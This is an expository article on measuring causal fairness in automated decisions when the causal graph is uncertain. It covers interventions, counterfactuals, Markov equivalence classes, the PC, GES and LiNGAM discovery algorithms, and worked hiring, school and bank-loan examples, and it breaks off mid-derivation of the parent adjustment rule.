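# Causal Fairness When the Causal Graph Is Uncertain

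## What causal fairness measures and why it needs a graph

Under causal fairness, an automated decision is unfair when a person's sex, race or other protected attribute is one of its causes. This is a stronger claim than saying that the attribute and the decision are correlated. The idea is familiar in law. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) note in *Causal Fairness Analysis* that plaintiffs in American discrimination cases must often show a strong causal link between the practice they challenge and the disparity they have measured.

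The standard example is the University of California, Berkeley, whose graduate school admitted 44.3% of male applicants and 34.6% of female applicants in 1973. But women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants, and within departments, admission rates tended to favour women slightly, as Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) recount in *Capuchin*. Whether these figures show discrimination depends on how sex, choice of department and admission influence one another.

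Hiring is a simpler case for defining the terms. Suppose a company uses software to sort job applicants. The protected attribute, A, is the applicant's sex. The features, X, are the other information the company has on file. In the example from *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020), these are education (E) and a hobby (R). The outcome, Y, records whether the company hired a past applicant, and the prediction, Ŷ (read "Y-hat"), is the software's estimate of Y for a new one. Y may reflect past prejudice, but the company can still change Ŷ. In this example, sex influences education and hobby, and all three influence hiring. Makhlouf and colleagues accept education as a legitimate reason to hire, but treat the hobby as a proxy for sex with no objective justification as a ground for hiring.

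### Structural causal models and their graphs

A structural causal model expresses such a story as equations. It contains unobserved background variables U and observed variables V. Each observed variable is a function of its direct causes and its own background term. For the hiring case, the equations are A = U_A, E = f_E(A, U_E), R = f_R(A, U_R) and Y = f_Y(A, E, R, U_Y). Each applicant corresponds to one setting of the background variables, and the functions then determine the applicant's observed variables.

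The causal graph records each variable's direct causes but not the form of the functions. It is called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG, because it has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and no loops, since a variable cannot cause itself, even through other variables. An arrow means only that a direct influence is possible, as the function may ignore that argument, but a missing arrow rules one out. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore treat the missing arrows as the graph's real assumptions.

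A variable can hold three positions in the graph that matter for fairness. Education and hobby are mediators because they lie on a path from A to Y and pass on some of A's influence. A confounder causes both A and Y, so the two are correlated even if neither affects the other. A collider has two arrows pointing into it. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car insurance market where people of a certain race and aggressive drivers both tend to buy red cars. Race and aggressiveness are unrelated in the population, and only aggressiveness causes accidents. Among owners of red cars, though, race and aggressiveness are correlated, because an owner who is not of that race is more likely to be an aggressive driver.

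### Interventions and counterfactuals

An intervention, written do(A = a), replaces the equation for A with the constant a and leaves every other equation unchanged. In the graph, this deletes the arrows into A. The resulting distribution can differ sharply from the distribution among people observed with A = a.

Makhlouf and colleagues show the difference with an invented school district, where software decides which teachers to fire and may be penalising those who have weak classes. The level of the class plays the part of A, and the school's location C is a confounder. Half the schools are in rich neighbourhoods, where 80% of classes are strong, and half in poor ones, where 80% are weak. In rich neighbourhoods the system fires 25% of teachers with weak classes and 6.75% of those with strong classes. In poor neighbourhoods it fires 1% and 2%. Across the district, teachers with weak classes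 and teachers with strong classes then lose their jobs at exactly the same rate, 5.8%. To find the effect of an intervention one has to weight the two locations as they occur in the whole district:

P(Y = 1 | do(A = a)) = Σ_c P(Y = 1 | A = a, C = c) × P(C = c)

If every teacher were assigned a weak class, the system would fire 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 13% of them, compared with 0.5 × 0.0675 + 0.5 × 0.02, or about 4.4%, if every teacher were assigned a strong class. The observed rates are equal despite this threefold difference because few teachers in rich neighbourhoods have weak classes.

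A counterfactual concerns one person and takes three steps to compute. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025) consider a tax authority whose software predicts fraud from a person's income I, scaled from 0 to 1. An auditor wants to know whether the software discriminates by nationality N (1 for local, 0 for immigrant). They model nationality and income as N = U_N and I = 0.5 + 0.2N + U_I. Bob is a local with an income of 0.9.

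1. Abduction infers the background variables from what is on record about Bob: U_N = 1 and U_I = 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.2.
2. Action replaces the equation for nationality with N = 0.
3. Prediction recomputes the rest with Bob's own background: I = 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 = 0.7.

The software gives Bob a fraud probability of 0.2, and it treats him fairly if it gives a similarly low probability to an immigrant with an income of 0.7. If the graph had no arrow from nationality to income, Bob's counterfactual income would stay at 0.9, and the auditor would be testing the software on a different person. When the record does not determine the background variables exactly, abduction gives a probability distribution over them, so the counterfactual is also a distribution.

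### The causal definitions of fairness

Write Y(a) for the value that Y would take had A been a. The total effect of a change from a to a′ runs along all causal paths:

TE = P(Y(a′) = 1) − P(Y(a) = 1)

To split it, let M(a) stand for the values the mediators would take had A been a. The natural direct effect changes A for the outcome and keeps the mediators where they would have been under a. The natural indirect effect, in the form that *Causal Fairness Analysis* uses, keeps A at a′ and moves only the mediators back:

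NDE = P(Y(a′, M(a)) = 1) − P(Y(a) = 1)

NIE = P(Y(a′, M(a)) = 1) − P(Y(a′) = 1)

It follows that TE = NDE − NIE. (Makhlouf and colleagues define the indirect effect from the other end, so figures from the two works do not compare directly.)

Makhlouf and colleagues give a table of twelve job applicants and stipulate the outcomes that no one could observe. If all twelve had been men, the company would have hired nine. If all had been women, it would have hired seven, so the total effect of being a woman is −2/12. If all had been women but with the education and hobbies they would have had as men, the company would have hired eight, so the direct effect is 8/12 − 9/12 = −1/12. The indirect effect is 8/12 − 7/12 = 1/12, because that education and those hobbies would have gotten the women one more job.

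The indirect effect combines the paths through education and the hobby, although only the hobby is objectionable. A path-specific effect can separate them. One picks a set π of unfair paths, computes the probability that Y = 1 when A takes the value a′ along those paths and a along all others, and subtracts P(Y(a) = 1) as before. With the direct path and the path through the hobby in π, Makhlouf and colleagues again count eight hires against nine, an unfair effect of −1/12. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) applies this idea to prediction by correcting the variables that A affects along unfair paths while keeping the rest of the information in them.

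Interventional fairness deals with legitimate influences by naming admissible features, X_ad, through which A may affect the decision. Education could be one. Zuo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs*, give the example of a construction company that selects for strength. The requirement is that, for all values a and a′ of the protected attribute, every value x of the admissible features and every prediction y,

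P(Ŷ = y | do(A = a), do(X_ad = x)) = P(Ŷ = y | do(A = a′), do(X_ad = x))

Salimi and colleagues, who devised the notion, used "interventional fairness" for a stricter requirement that allows no admissible features, and called the version that allows them "justifiable fairness". Later authors mostly use "interventional fairness" for the formula above.

Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed, applies the three steps of the Bob example to the prediction. Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for a person with features x and attribute a, for every y and every other value a′,

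P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

Both sides of the equation condition on the same person's record, and only the hypothetical value of A differs. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) therefore classes counterfactual fairness as an individual-level notion and interventional fairness as a group-level one.

Group averages can hide discrimination. In an example from *Causal Fairness Analysis*, a start-up favours men by 20 percentage points among younger applicants and women by 20 points among older ones. The two age groups are equally large, so the direct effect is ½ × 0.2 − ½ × 0.2 = 0. Counterfactual fairness detects this bias, provided age is among the features, but it can miss other cases. Salimi and colleagues imagine a college that uses an unrecorded coin toss to decide whether to admit each applicant only if they are male or only if they are female.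 Every applicant would have received the opposite decision had their sex been different. Yet given the recorded data, the chance of admission is one half for either sex, so the two sides of the counterfactual fairness formula are equal.

### Predicting from what A cannot affect

A descendant of A is a variable reachable from A by following arrows forward. Kusner and colleagues prove that a prediction is counterfactually fair if it is a function only of non-descendants of A. Changing A in the model affects only its descendants, so the distribution of the non-descendants, and of any function of them, stays the same. Zuo and colleagues state the counterpart for interventional fairness, where the prediction may also use admissible features.

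The lemma is attractive because it requires only sorting the features into descendants and non-descendants of A, without any equations. However, it may leave few features to use. In a study of American law students, Kusner and colleagues judged that race and sex affect both the entrance test and earlier grades, which left them no observed feature to use. The lemma also allows a predictor to use causes of A. For example, a mother's race is a cause of her child's race, not a descendant of it, so a predictor could use it. Kusner and colleagues reply that the fault then lies in the choice of protected attributes, which should also include the mother's race.

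Avoiding descendants of the protected attribute is sufficient for counterfactual fairness but not necessary. In the car insurer example, red-car ownership descends from race, but if the model is linear, regressing accidents on both race and red-car ownership is equivalent to regressing them on aggressiveness, which is counterfactually fair. Dropping race from the regression makes the predictor unfair, even though it seems cautious, because red-car ownership then acts as a proxy for race. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) gives a simpler example. Let X = A + ε, where A is the protected attribute and ε is a person's own background term, and predict with X − A. Raising A by one also raises X by one, so the prediction stays at ε.

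Such a predictor depends on the equation as well as the graph. Silva points out that the cancellation fails for anyone whose ε would have been different under a different A, and that no experiment could show which of the two models is right. *Counterfactually Fair Representation* (2023) nevertheless aims to build counterfactually fair predictors from all the features, because in some problems nearly every feature descends from A.

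### Reading independences off a graph

A graph implies that certain variables should be independent of each other, which an analyst can check against data. The rule for finding these independences is d-separation. Association can pass along a path in the graph whichever way the arrows point. It passes through a mediator or a common cause unless the analyst conditions on that variable, that is, compares only cases in which it has the same value. A collider blocks association unless the analyst conditions on the collider or one of its descendants. Two variables are d-separated given a set of others when conditioning on that set leaves no open path between them.

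If the graph is right, d-separated variables are independent in the data. Faithfulness is the assumption that the converse also holds, so that every independence in the data comes from d-separation and none from effects that happen to cancel. Silva's predictor violates this assumption. A affects Ŷ both directly and through X, but the two effects cancel exactly, so A and Ŷ are independent. Someone who inferred the graph from independences alone would conclude that A has no influence on Ŷ.

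A further assumption is that there are no hidden common causes, meaning unrecorded variables that influence two or more of the recorded ones. In the equations, this means that the background terms are independent of one another. If nobody had recorded where the schools were, the adjustment that uncovered the 13% would have been impossible. Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022) make this assumption in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, as does Chikahara, but real datasets can easily violate it.

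### Why a statistical criterion does not settle the matter

Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive prediction across groups: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1). Anyone with the predictions and group labels can check this by counting, without a causal graph.

Demographic parity neither implies counterfactual fairness nor follows from it, as Silva shows. If age and sex are correlated among applicants but neither causes the other, a predictor that uses age alone is counterfactually fair by the lemma and can still violate parity. Conversely, suppose the company standardises a test score within each sex, subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If the scores are normally distributed, parity holds by construction. Counterfactual fairness depends on the correlation ρ between a person's score and the score the same person would have had with the other sex.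 If a man's standardised score is z, his score as a woman would have had mean ρz and variance 1 − ρ². Nobody observes both scores, so the data cannot determine ρ.

We also can't tell what caused a gap from the rates alone. Plečko and Bareinboim give two models of the Berkeley case with the same gap of 14 percentage points between men and women. In the first, the university ignores sex, but men are 20 points more likely to apply to the sciences, where the admission rate is 70 points higher, so the gap is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. In the second, the department has no effect on admission, and the university raises men's chance of admission by 14 points because they are male.

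Data on departments would distinguish these two models, but comparing men and women within each department can mislead, as an example from Salimi and colleagues shows. A college admits exactly the qualified applicants, who make up half of each sex. One department admits 80% of the women who apply to it and 100% of the men, and the other admits 20% of the women and 44.4% of the men, so women appear to be disadvantaged in both. But qualifications and sex both influence which department people apply to, so the department is a collider, and comparing applicants within it creates an association between sex and qualification that does not exist in the population. Setting sex and department by intervention gives an admission rate of one half for everyone.

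So the graph determines which comparison is the right one, and each criterion draws on a different part of it.

| Criterion | What one needs from the graph |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Nothing |
| Total effect | The confounders of A and the outcome |
| Direct and indirect effects | Those confounders, the mediators, and any confounders of mediators and outcome |
| Path-specific effect | Also the arrows among the mediators, to tell fair paths from unfair ones |
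| Interventional fairness | The variables to adjust for when setting A and the admissible features |
| Counterfactual fairness | The descendants of A; the equations too, if the predictor uses any descendant |

One way to avoid needing the graph is to build a classifier that uses only admissible features. Salimi and colleagues observe that such a classifier meets their definition under any graph, because fixing those features fixes the prediction. They also found that dropping even one inadmissible feature can reduce accuracy.

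In all other cases someone has to supply the graph, and even perfect knowledge of the observed distribution may not be enough to find it. If we reverse one arrow in the school district example, so that the level of the class influences the location, the observed probabilities stay the same because the two graphs belong to the same equivalence class. Location is now a mediator and A has no causes, so setting A is no different from observing it. The system fires 5.8% of teachers whichever class they have, and the total effect falls from 8.6 percentage points to zero. The reversed arrow is absurd for schools, but ruling it out requires knowledge of schools beyond the observed distribution.

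## What data cannot decide: equivalence classes and CPDAGs

In the school district, reversing one arrow left every observed probability unchanged. Causal discovery algorithms, which infer causal graphs from data, therefore often return a set of graphs instead of one. An analyst can shrink the set with outside knowledge or assumptions about the form of the equations.

### Four graphs on three variables

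Suppose a bank has recorded each loan applicant's religion (A), neighbourhood (C) and whether it granted the loan (Y). Religion and loans are correlated across the city, but not among applicants from the same neighbourhood. Three graphs fit this pattern:

- The chain A → C → Y: religion influences where people live, and the bank decides by neighbourhood.
- The fork A ← C → Y: people tend to take up the religion of their neighbours, and the bank again decides by neighbourhood.
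- The reversed chain A ← C ← Y: a loan determines where people can afford to live, and the neighbourhood then influences their religion.

Each of these graphs has only one path between A and Y, and conditioning on C blocks it. All three therefore imply that A and Y are independent given C, and they imply no other independence.

They can also match in every single probability. Say that half the applicants follow the religion in question, that 80% of followers and 20% of other applicants live in the north of the city, and that the bank grants loans to 30% of northern applicants and 70% of southern ones. Under the chain, the probability that an applicant is a follower, lives in the north and gets a loan is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.12. The fork starts with the neighbourhood. Half of all applicants live in the north and 80% of those are followers, so the product is again 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3. The reversed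 chain starts with the loan. Half of all applicants get one, 30% of those live in the north, and 80% of northerners are followers, which makes 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.12. The other seven combinations agree as well, because Bayes' rule turns each factorisation into the next:

P(a) P(c | a) P(y | c) = P(c) P(a | c) P(y | c) = P(y) P(c | y) P(a | c)

The collider A → C ← Y, by contrast, implies that religion and loans are independent across the whole city but generally dependent within a neighbourhood. Here 38% of followers and 62% of other applicants get a loan, so the data rule out the collider.

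*Causal Discovery for Fairness* (Binkytė-Sadauskienė, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2022) stresses that no amount of observational data can distinguish a chain from a fork, even if every independence test gives the correct answer. The difference matters because religion affects the loan only in the chain. A randomised experiment would distinguish the two, but it would require assigning religions to people at random.

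### When two graphs are equivalent

A Markov equivalence class contains all the DAGs that imply the same conditional independences. Verma and Pearl found in 1990 that two DAGs belong to the same class exactly when they have the same skeleton and the same v-structures (He, Jia and Yu, 2013, *Reversible MCMC on Markov equivalence classes of sparse directed acyclic graphs*). The skeleton is the graph without its arrowheads. A v-structure is a pair of arrows X → Z ← Y where no edge joins X and Y.

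The theorem makes sense because independences reveal both the skeleton and the v-structures. Some conditioning set separates two variables exactly when no edge joins them, so the independences determine the skeleton. For the v-structures, take a trio X – Z – Y in which X and Y are not adjacent. Every set that separates X from Y excludes Z if Z is a collider and includes it otherwise. If X and Y are adjacent, no set separates them, so this clue is unavailable. In the school district, location, class level and firing are all adjacent to one another, so there are no independences and no v-structures, and all six ways of ordering the three variables are equivalent.

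There is also a test, due to Chickering, for whether a single arrow can be reversed without leaving the class. The arrow X → Z passes exactly when X and Z have the same parents (direct causes in the graph), not counting X itself. In the chain A → C → Y, the arrow A → C passes because neither variable has another parent. The arrow C → Y fails because C has the parent A and Y does not, and reversing it would create the collider A → C ← Y. After A → C is reversed, however, C → Y passes too, and reversing it gives the reversed chain A ← C ← Y. Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman (2025) use this test in the proofs of *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes*.

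A CPDAG (completed partially directed acyclic graph) represents the whole equivalence class as a single graph. It has the skeleton that all members share, with an arrow wherever they agree on an edge's direction and an undirected edge wherever they disagree. The CPDAG for the three loan graphs is A – C – Y.

### The PC algorithm, step by step

The PC algorithm (Spirtes and Glymour, 1991) builds the CPDAG from independence tests. Suppose the bank example has two more variables, the applicant's credit score (S) and years in employment (E). The true graph is A → C → S ← E, with a further arrow S → Y because the bank now decides by credit score alone. Assume also that every independence test is correct, which limited samples do not guarantee.

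PC first finds the skeleton. It starts with an edge between each of the ten pairs of variables and deletes an edge as soon as it finds that the two variables are independent given some set of other variables. It tries the empty set first, then sets of one variable, then sets of two. It draws these sets only from the current neighbours of the two variables, which saves many tests in a sparse graph.

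| Variables held fixed | Independences PC finds | Edges left |
|---|---|---|
| None | A and E; C and E | 8 |
| One | A and S given C; A and Y given C; C and Y given S; E and Y given S | 4 |
| Two | None | 4 |

The remaining edges are A – C, C – S, S – E and S – Y, and no variable has enough neighbours for a larger conditioning set.

Next, PC looks for v-structures. For each trio whose outer variables are not adjacent, it checks whether the set that separated them contained the middle variable. C and E were independent with nothing held fixed, so S must be a collider between them, and PC draws C → S ← E. In the other trios (A – C – S, C – S – Y and E – S – Y), the separating set contained the middle variable, so none of them is a v-structure.

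Finally, PC applies the orientation rules from *Causal inference and causal explanation with background knowledge* (Meek, 2013; first published in 1995). Each rule orients an edge because the opposite direction would create a loop, or a v-structure that the data have already excluded.

- Rule 1: if X → Z – Y, and X and Y are not adjacent, draw Z → Y. Otherwise Z would be the centre of a new v-structure.
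- Rule 2: if X → Z → Y and X – Y, draw X → Y. Otherwise there would be a loop.
- Rule 3: if X has undirected edges to Y, Z and W, and Z → Y ← W where Z and W are not adjacent, draw X → Y. With Y → X, rule 2 would force Z → X and W → X, which is a new v-structure.

In the bank's graph, rule 1 applies to C → S – Y and gives S → Y. No rule applies to A – C. Meek proved that these three rules find every arrow that all members of a class share, so the independences cannot orient any more edges. The class has two members, one with A → C and one with C → A. Neighbourhood, credit score and loan all descend from religion in the first, while religion has no descendants in the second.

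The result depends on faithfulness as well as on the tests. If the direct effect of A on Y cancels the effect through a mediator M, as in Silva's predictor, PC deletes the edge between A and Y. Because A and Y are then independent without conditioning on M, PC draws A → M ← Y, as Binkytė-Sadauskienė and colleagues point out. This graph has no undirected edges, but it wrongly shows Y as a cause of M and omits the direct effect of A on Y.

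Score-based methods search for the graph that fits best instead of testing independences one at a time. GES (greedy equivalence search) moves from one CPDAG to another. Starting with no edges, it keeps making the addition that raises the score most, and when no addition helps it deletes edges in the same way. The usual score is the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = ln L − (k/2) ln N

L is the likelihood of the data under the best-fitting parameters, k is the number of parameters and N is the sample size. The second term penalises unnecessary edges. GES cannot distinguish between members of an equivalence class either, because Meek notes that such scores are identical for equivalent graphs.

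### What background knowledge adds

Analysts often know something about a causal relation that the data don't show. Adding such knowledge to a CPDAG gives an MPDAG (maximally oriented partially directed acyclic graph). Meek's procedure adds the known arrows one at a time, applying the orientation rules after each until they orient no more edges. It fails if a known arrow contradicts an existing arrow or joins two variables that are not adjacent.

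Knowing the direction of one edge can determine the direction of others. Suppose that A in the three-variable CPDAG A – C – Y is race instead of religion. Moving house does not change a person's race, so the analyst draws A → C. Rule 1 then gives C → Y, which leaves only the chain. The opposite arrow, C → A, would have left two graphs, the fork and the reversed chain.

With background knowledge, the procedure also needs a fourth rule. If X → Z → Y, X and Y are not adjacent, and W is adjacent to all three, with W – X and W – Y undirected, the rule orients W – Y as W → Y. The opposite arrow, Y → W, would force Z → W and then X → W by rule 2, creating the new v-structure X → W ← Y. According to *Do we become wiser with time?* (2023), rules 1 to 3 produce the CPDAG, and rules 1 to 4 together with the known arrows produce the MPDAG.

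That work is about tiers, the most common form of background knowledge in fairness studies. The analyst groups the variables by time, and a variable cannot cause anything in an earlier group. This orients every edge between groups. An edge within a group is oriented only if the orientation rules require it. For example, if race (A) is in an earlier group than both C and Y, the tiers give A → C, and rule 1 then gives C → Y.

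Reading an MPDAG takes more care than reading a CPDAG. *Interpreting and using CPDAGs with background knowledge* (Perković, Kalisch and Maathuis, 2017) shows this with a four-variable example, relabelled here because A already stands for the protected attribute. The undirected edges form a square, P – Q – R – T – P, with a diagonal Q – T. Ten DAGs belong to this class. If we learn that T → Q, five DAGs remain, but the other four edges stay undirected. Taken alone, the path Q – R – T suggests that Q might cause T through R, but that would create a cycle with T → Q. The paper therefore counts a path as possibly causal only if no arrow in the graph, on or off the path, leads from a later variable on the path back to an earlier one.

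All of this depends on the background knowledge being right. *Integrating Background Knowledge for Scalable Causal Discovery* (2026) assumes for its theoretical results that the known arrows never contradict the true graph. Meek's procedure offers little protection if they do. In the bank's five-variable CPDAG, A – C is undirected, so the procedure accepts either A → C or C → A, without warning an analyst who picks the wrong one.

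### How many graphs remain

The size of an equivalence class depends on the undirected edges in its CPDAG. If they form a tree on all p variables, the class has exactly p members. Each choice of root gives one member, with every edge pointing away from the root; any other orientation makes two arrows meet and creates a v-structure. The CPDAG A – C – Y is such a tree and has three members. If every pair of variables is adjacent, there can be no v-structures, and each of the p! orderings gives a different member, which makes 3,628,800 graphs for ten variables.

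When the undirected edges of a CPDAG form separate pieces, each piece can be oriented independently. The size of the class is then the product of the number of valid orientations of each piece, and *Counting and Sampling from Markov Equivalent DAGs Using Clique Trees* (2018) builds on this fact. These products grow quickly. Suppose C → S ← E is a v-structure in which C and E each belong to an undirected tree of three variables. The skeleton is a tree on seven variables, but the class has 3 × 3 = 9 members, compared with seven if every edge were undirected. The product rule does not carry over to MPDAGs. In the example with the square, any acyclic orientation of the four undirected edges makes two arrows meet somewhere, and whether that is allowed depends on the diagonal.

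In *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models*, Gillispie and Perlman (2013) counted every equivalence class on up to ten variables and found that most are small. With ten variables, there are about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ classes, which contain 3.73 graphs on average. About 27.5% contain a single graph, so the independences alone determine it, and 99% contain 24 or fewer.

But these figures weight all graphs equally, and most graphs on ten variables are dense. The median class has 25 of the 45 possible edges. Jahn and colleagues expect useful real-world causal graphs to be sparse, and for sparse random graphs they prove a very different result. If q is the probability of including each possible arrow, the size of the class is, with high probability, at least 2 raised to a power of the order of

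(1/q) / (log(1/q))²

When the average number of neighbours stays constant as variables are added, 1/q grows in proportion to the number of variables, so the size of the class grows almost exponentially. The proof uses Chickering's test. If a variable has no parents and is the only parent of one of its children, the arrow between them can be reversed without leaving the class. If a graph has m such arrows and no two share a variable, any combination of them can be reversed, so the class has at least 2^m members, which is more than a million when m is 20.

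Yangbo He and colleagues sampled equivalence classes of sparse graphs with up to a thousand variables and found that most edges are directed and most undirected pieces are small. The classes can still be enormous, because the number of pieces grew roughly linearly with the number of variables, and the size of a class is the product of the number of ways to orient each piece.

For fairness, the location of the undirected edges matters more than the number of graphs in the class. Meek proved that if a CPDAG contains X → Z and Z – W, it also contains X → W. It follows that if no undirected edge touches the protected attribute A, then A has the same parents and descendants in every member of the class. Without hidden common causes, A's total effect on the decision is therefore the same in all of them, however many there are. The class for the bank's five-variable graph has only two members, but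 the one undirected edge in its CPDAG touches A, so this result does not apply.

Hidden common causes increase the ambiguity. For random graphs that allow them, Jahn and colleagues prove that the expected size of an equivalence class grows at least exponentially in the square of the number of variables. Graphs in such a class can have different skeletons, so the data may not determine whether two variables are adjacent.

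### What assumptions about noise can buy

In a later version of *Causal Discovery for Fairness*, Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2023) report an experiment with artificial data that shows these limits in practice. They chose a graph with six variables and seven arrows, in which each variable was a weighted sum of its parents plus Gaussian (normally distributed) noise. For instance, X5 was 1.3 × X2 + 1.2 × X3 plus noise. They generated 100,000 samples and ran PC, GES and FCI, a generalisation of PC that allows for hidden common causes.

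All three algorithms returned the same CPDAG, which had the right skeleton, four correctly directed arrows and three undirected edges. More samples would not have oriented those three edges, because reversing some of them in the true graph and adjusting the weights and noise levels can give exactly the same joint distribution. Background knowledge that X1 precedes X2 would orient the edge between them as X1 → X2. It would also orient a second edge away from X2, because pointing that edge into X2 would create a new v-structure.

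The fourth algorithm they tried, LiNGAM, makes the stronger assumptions that every relation is linear and the noise is not Gaussian. If the noise were Gaussian, we could not tell from the data which of two linearly related variables causes the other. For example, let X have a normal distribution with variance 1, and let Z = 0.6X + ε, where ε is independent Gaussian noise with variance 0.64. Z then also has variance 1, and the equation X = 0.6Z + ε′ fits just as well, because the residual ε′ = X − 0.6Z is uncorrelated with Z, and for jointly Gaussian variables that means it is independent of Z.

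Now let X and ε be uniform between −1 and 1, and let Z = X + ε. Regressing Z on X leaves the residual ε, which is independent of X. Regressing X on Z gives a slope of 0.5 and the residual X − 0.5Z, which is uncorrelated with Z but not independent of it. When Z = 2, X and ε must both be 1, so the residual is 0, but when Z = 0, the residual can be anything from −1 to 1. Only the direction X → Z leaves an independent residual, so we can infer the arrow from two variables alone.

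The appendix of *Causal Discovery for Fairness* describes DirectLiNGAM, a version of LiNGAM that applies this idea to a whole dataset. For each variable, the algorithm regresses the others on it and measures how nearly independent that variable is of the residuals. The most nearly independent variable goes first in the causal order. The algorithm then subtracts that variable's influence from the rest and repeats the search. Once the order is complete, it regresses each variable on those before it and drops the small weights.

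On the Gaussian data, LiNGAM oriented every edge but got the graph wrong. When Binkytė and colleagues repeated the experiment with uniform noise, LiNGAM recovered the true graph, including the three edges that the other algorithms could not orient. The result still depended on the cutoff below which they dropped edge weights. They used 0.05, and with a cutoff of 0.03 a false edge appeared between X3 and X6.

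LiNGAM's failure on Gaussian data is more troubling than an undirected edge in a CPDAG. The undirected edge shows that the data cannot determine the direction, whereas LiNGAM returns a complete DAG even when its assumptions fail. With Gaussian noise, both directions leave independent residuals, so the direction LiNGAM returns depends on chance differences in the sample. The graph does not show this tie, but an analyst could detect it by testing the residuals in both directions.

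Additive-noise methods replace linearity with a more flexible assumption, Z = f(X) + ε, where f may be a curve and ε is independent of X. For most nonlinear functions, no equation of this form fits in the reverse direction, even if the noise is Gaussian. But the assumption is still strong, as Zuo and colleagues say of both additive noise and linearity. If the noise in Z grows with X, for example, the residuals may depend on the presumed cause in both directions, and a method that has to choose will pick the direction with the weaker dependence.

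LiNGAM also requires continuous variables, and in fairness problems the protected attribute and the decision are often categorical. Binkytė and colleagues could not apply it to COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants in Florida, or to Adult, a dataset on incomes, because both mix categorical and continuous variables. For these datasets they had to use the algorithms that leave edges undirected, with time order as the only background knowledge.

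## How one undecided arrow changes the measured unfairness

The bank's records on religion, neighbourhood and loans fit a chain, a fork and a reversed chain equally well. To see how far these graphs disagree about unfairness, let A = 0 for followers of the religion and A = 1 for other applicants, and let C = 1 for the south of the city. Half the applicants are followers and half live in the south. With the same figures as before, P(C = 1 | A = 1) = 0.8, P(C = 1 | A = 0) = 0.2, and the chance of a loan depends only on the neighbourhood:

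P(Y = 1 | C = c) = 0.3 + 0.4c

If religion influences where people live (A → C), setting everyone's A to 1 would put 80% of applicants in the south, and 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 62% would get a loan. Setting A to 0 would put 20% there, and 38% would get a loan, so the total effect is 0.24. If the influence runs the other way (C → A), changing people's religion would not change where they live. Half of applicants would still live in the south and half would still get a loan, so the total effect is 0. An auditor therefore finds either a 24-point disadvantage for followers or none, depending on the arrow's direction, which cannot be determined from the data.

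### Adding a direct effect

Now suppose loan officers also favour non-followers by ten points in both parts of the city:

P(Y = 1 | A = a, C = c) = 0.3 + 0.4c + 0.1a

A and Y are no longer independent given C, so every pair of variables is adjacent and all six orderings fit the data. But the loan decision comes last in time, so only two graphs remain.

| | If A → C | If C → A |
|---|---|---|
| Observed gap in loan rates | 0.34 | 0.34 |
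| Total effect | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Direct effect | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Indirect effect | 0.24 | 0 |

The table uses Binkytė-Sadauskienė and colleagues' definition of the indirect effect, which holds A at 0 and changes only the neighbourhood, to what it would have been under A = 1. *Causal Fairness Analysis* instead holds A at 1 and changes the neighbourhood to what it would have been under A = 0, which gives −0.24. Both graphs show discrimination against followers, but only one shows part of it operating through their neighbourhood.

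The two graphs give the same direct effect only because the officers' bias is the same in both neighbourhoods. Suppose the officers favoured non-followers by 20 points in the south and not at all in the north. Under C → A, half of all applicants live in the south, so the direct effect is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. Under A → C, the natural direct effect uses the neighbourhoods applicants would live in if they were all followers. In that case 20% would live in the south, so the effect is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Binkytė-Sadauskienė and colleagues give a single formula for both graphs, which weights each neighbourhood by its share of the population. The formula is correct when C is a confounder, but when C is a mediator it holds only if the direct effect does not vary with C.

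### When software makes the decision

Suppose the bank replaces its officers with software that uses only the neighbourhood and outputs the score 0.3 + 0.4C. The total effect of religion on the average score is again 0.24 or 0, depending on the arrow's direction. If the bank then approves every application that scores above 0.5, it approves all southerners and no northerners, and the total effect on approvals is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.60 or 0. The threshold more than doubles the difference that the arrow's direction makes. If the software also uses religion and outputs 0.3 + 0.4C + 0.1A, the effect on the average score is 0.34 or 0.10, as it was with the officers.

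The bank knows what its software takes as input, so the arrows into Ŷ are certain. Zuo and colleagues add Ŷ to the graph as a child of every other variable, and prove that if the graph of the features is an MPDAG, the enlarged graph is one too. All the uncertainty about a prediction therefore comes from arrows among the features.

By the lemma of Kusner and colleagues, the software that sees only the neighbourhood is counterfactually fair if C → A, because the neighbourhood is then not a descendant of religion. If A → C, it is unfair, but the data do not determine how unfair it is to a particular person. Take a follower in the north whom the software refused. We know only that 20% of followers and 80% of others live in the south. If all southern followers would stay in the south after leaving the religion, 60% of all followers would move there from the north, which is three quarters of northern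 followers. At the other extreme, every northern follower would move south and every southern follower would move north, which also puts 80% in the south. The probability that the software would have approved this applicant if they were not a follower is therefore between 0.75 and 1.

### Why the total effect depends only on the arrows at A

In the bank example the disputed arrow touches the protected attribute. Arrows elsewhere in the graph matter much less for the total effect, as a short derivation shows. The joint distribution is a product of one factor for each variable, the probability of that variable given its parents. Setting A to a removes A's own factor and leaves the others alone. Writing pa for the values of A's parents, we get, for every combination of values v in which A = a,

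P(v | do(A = a)) = P(v) / P(a | pa)

Summing over everything except the outcome gives the rule of parent adjustment:

P(y | do(A = a)) = Σ_pa P(y | a, pa) × P(pa)

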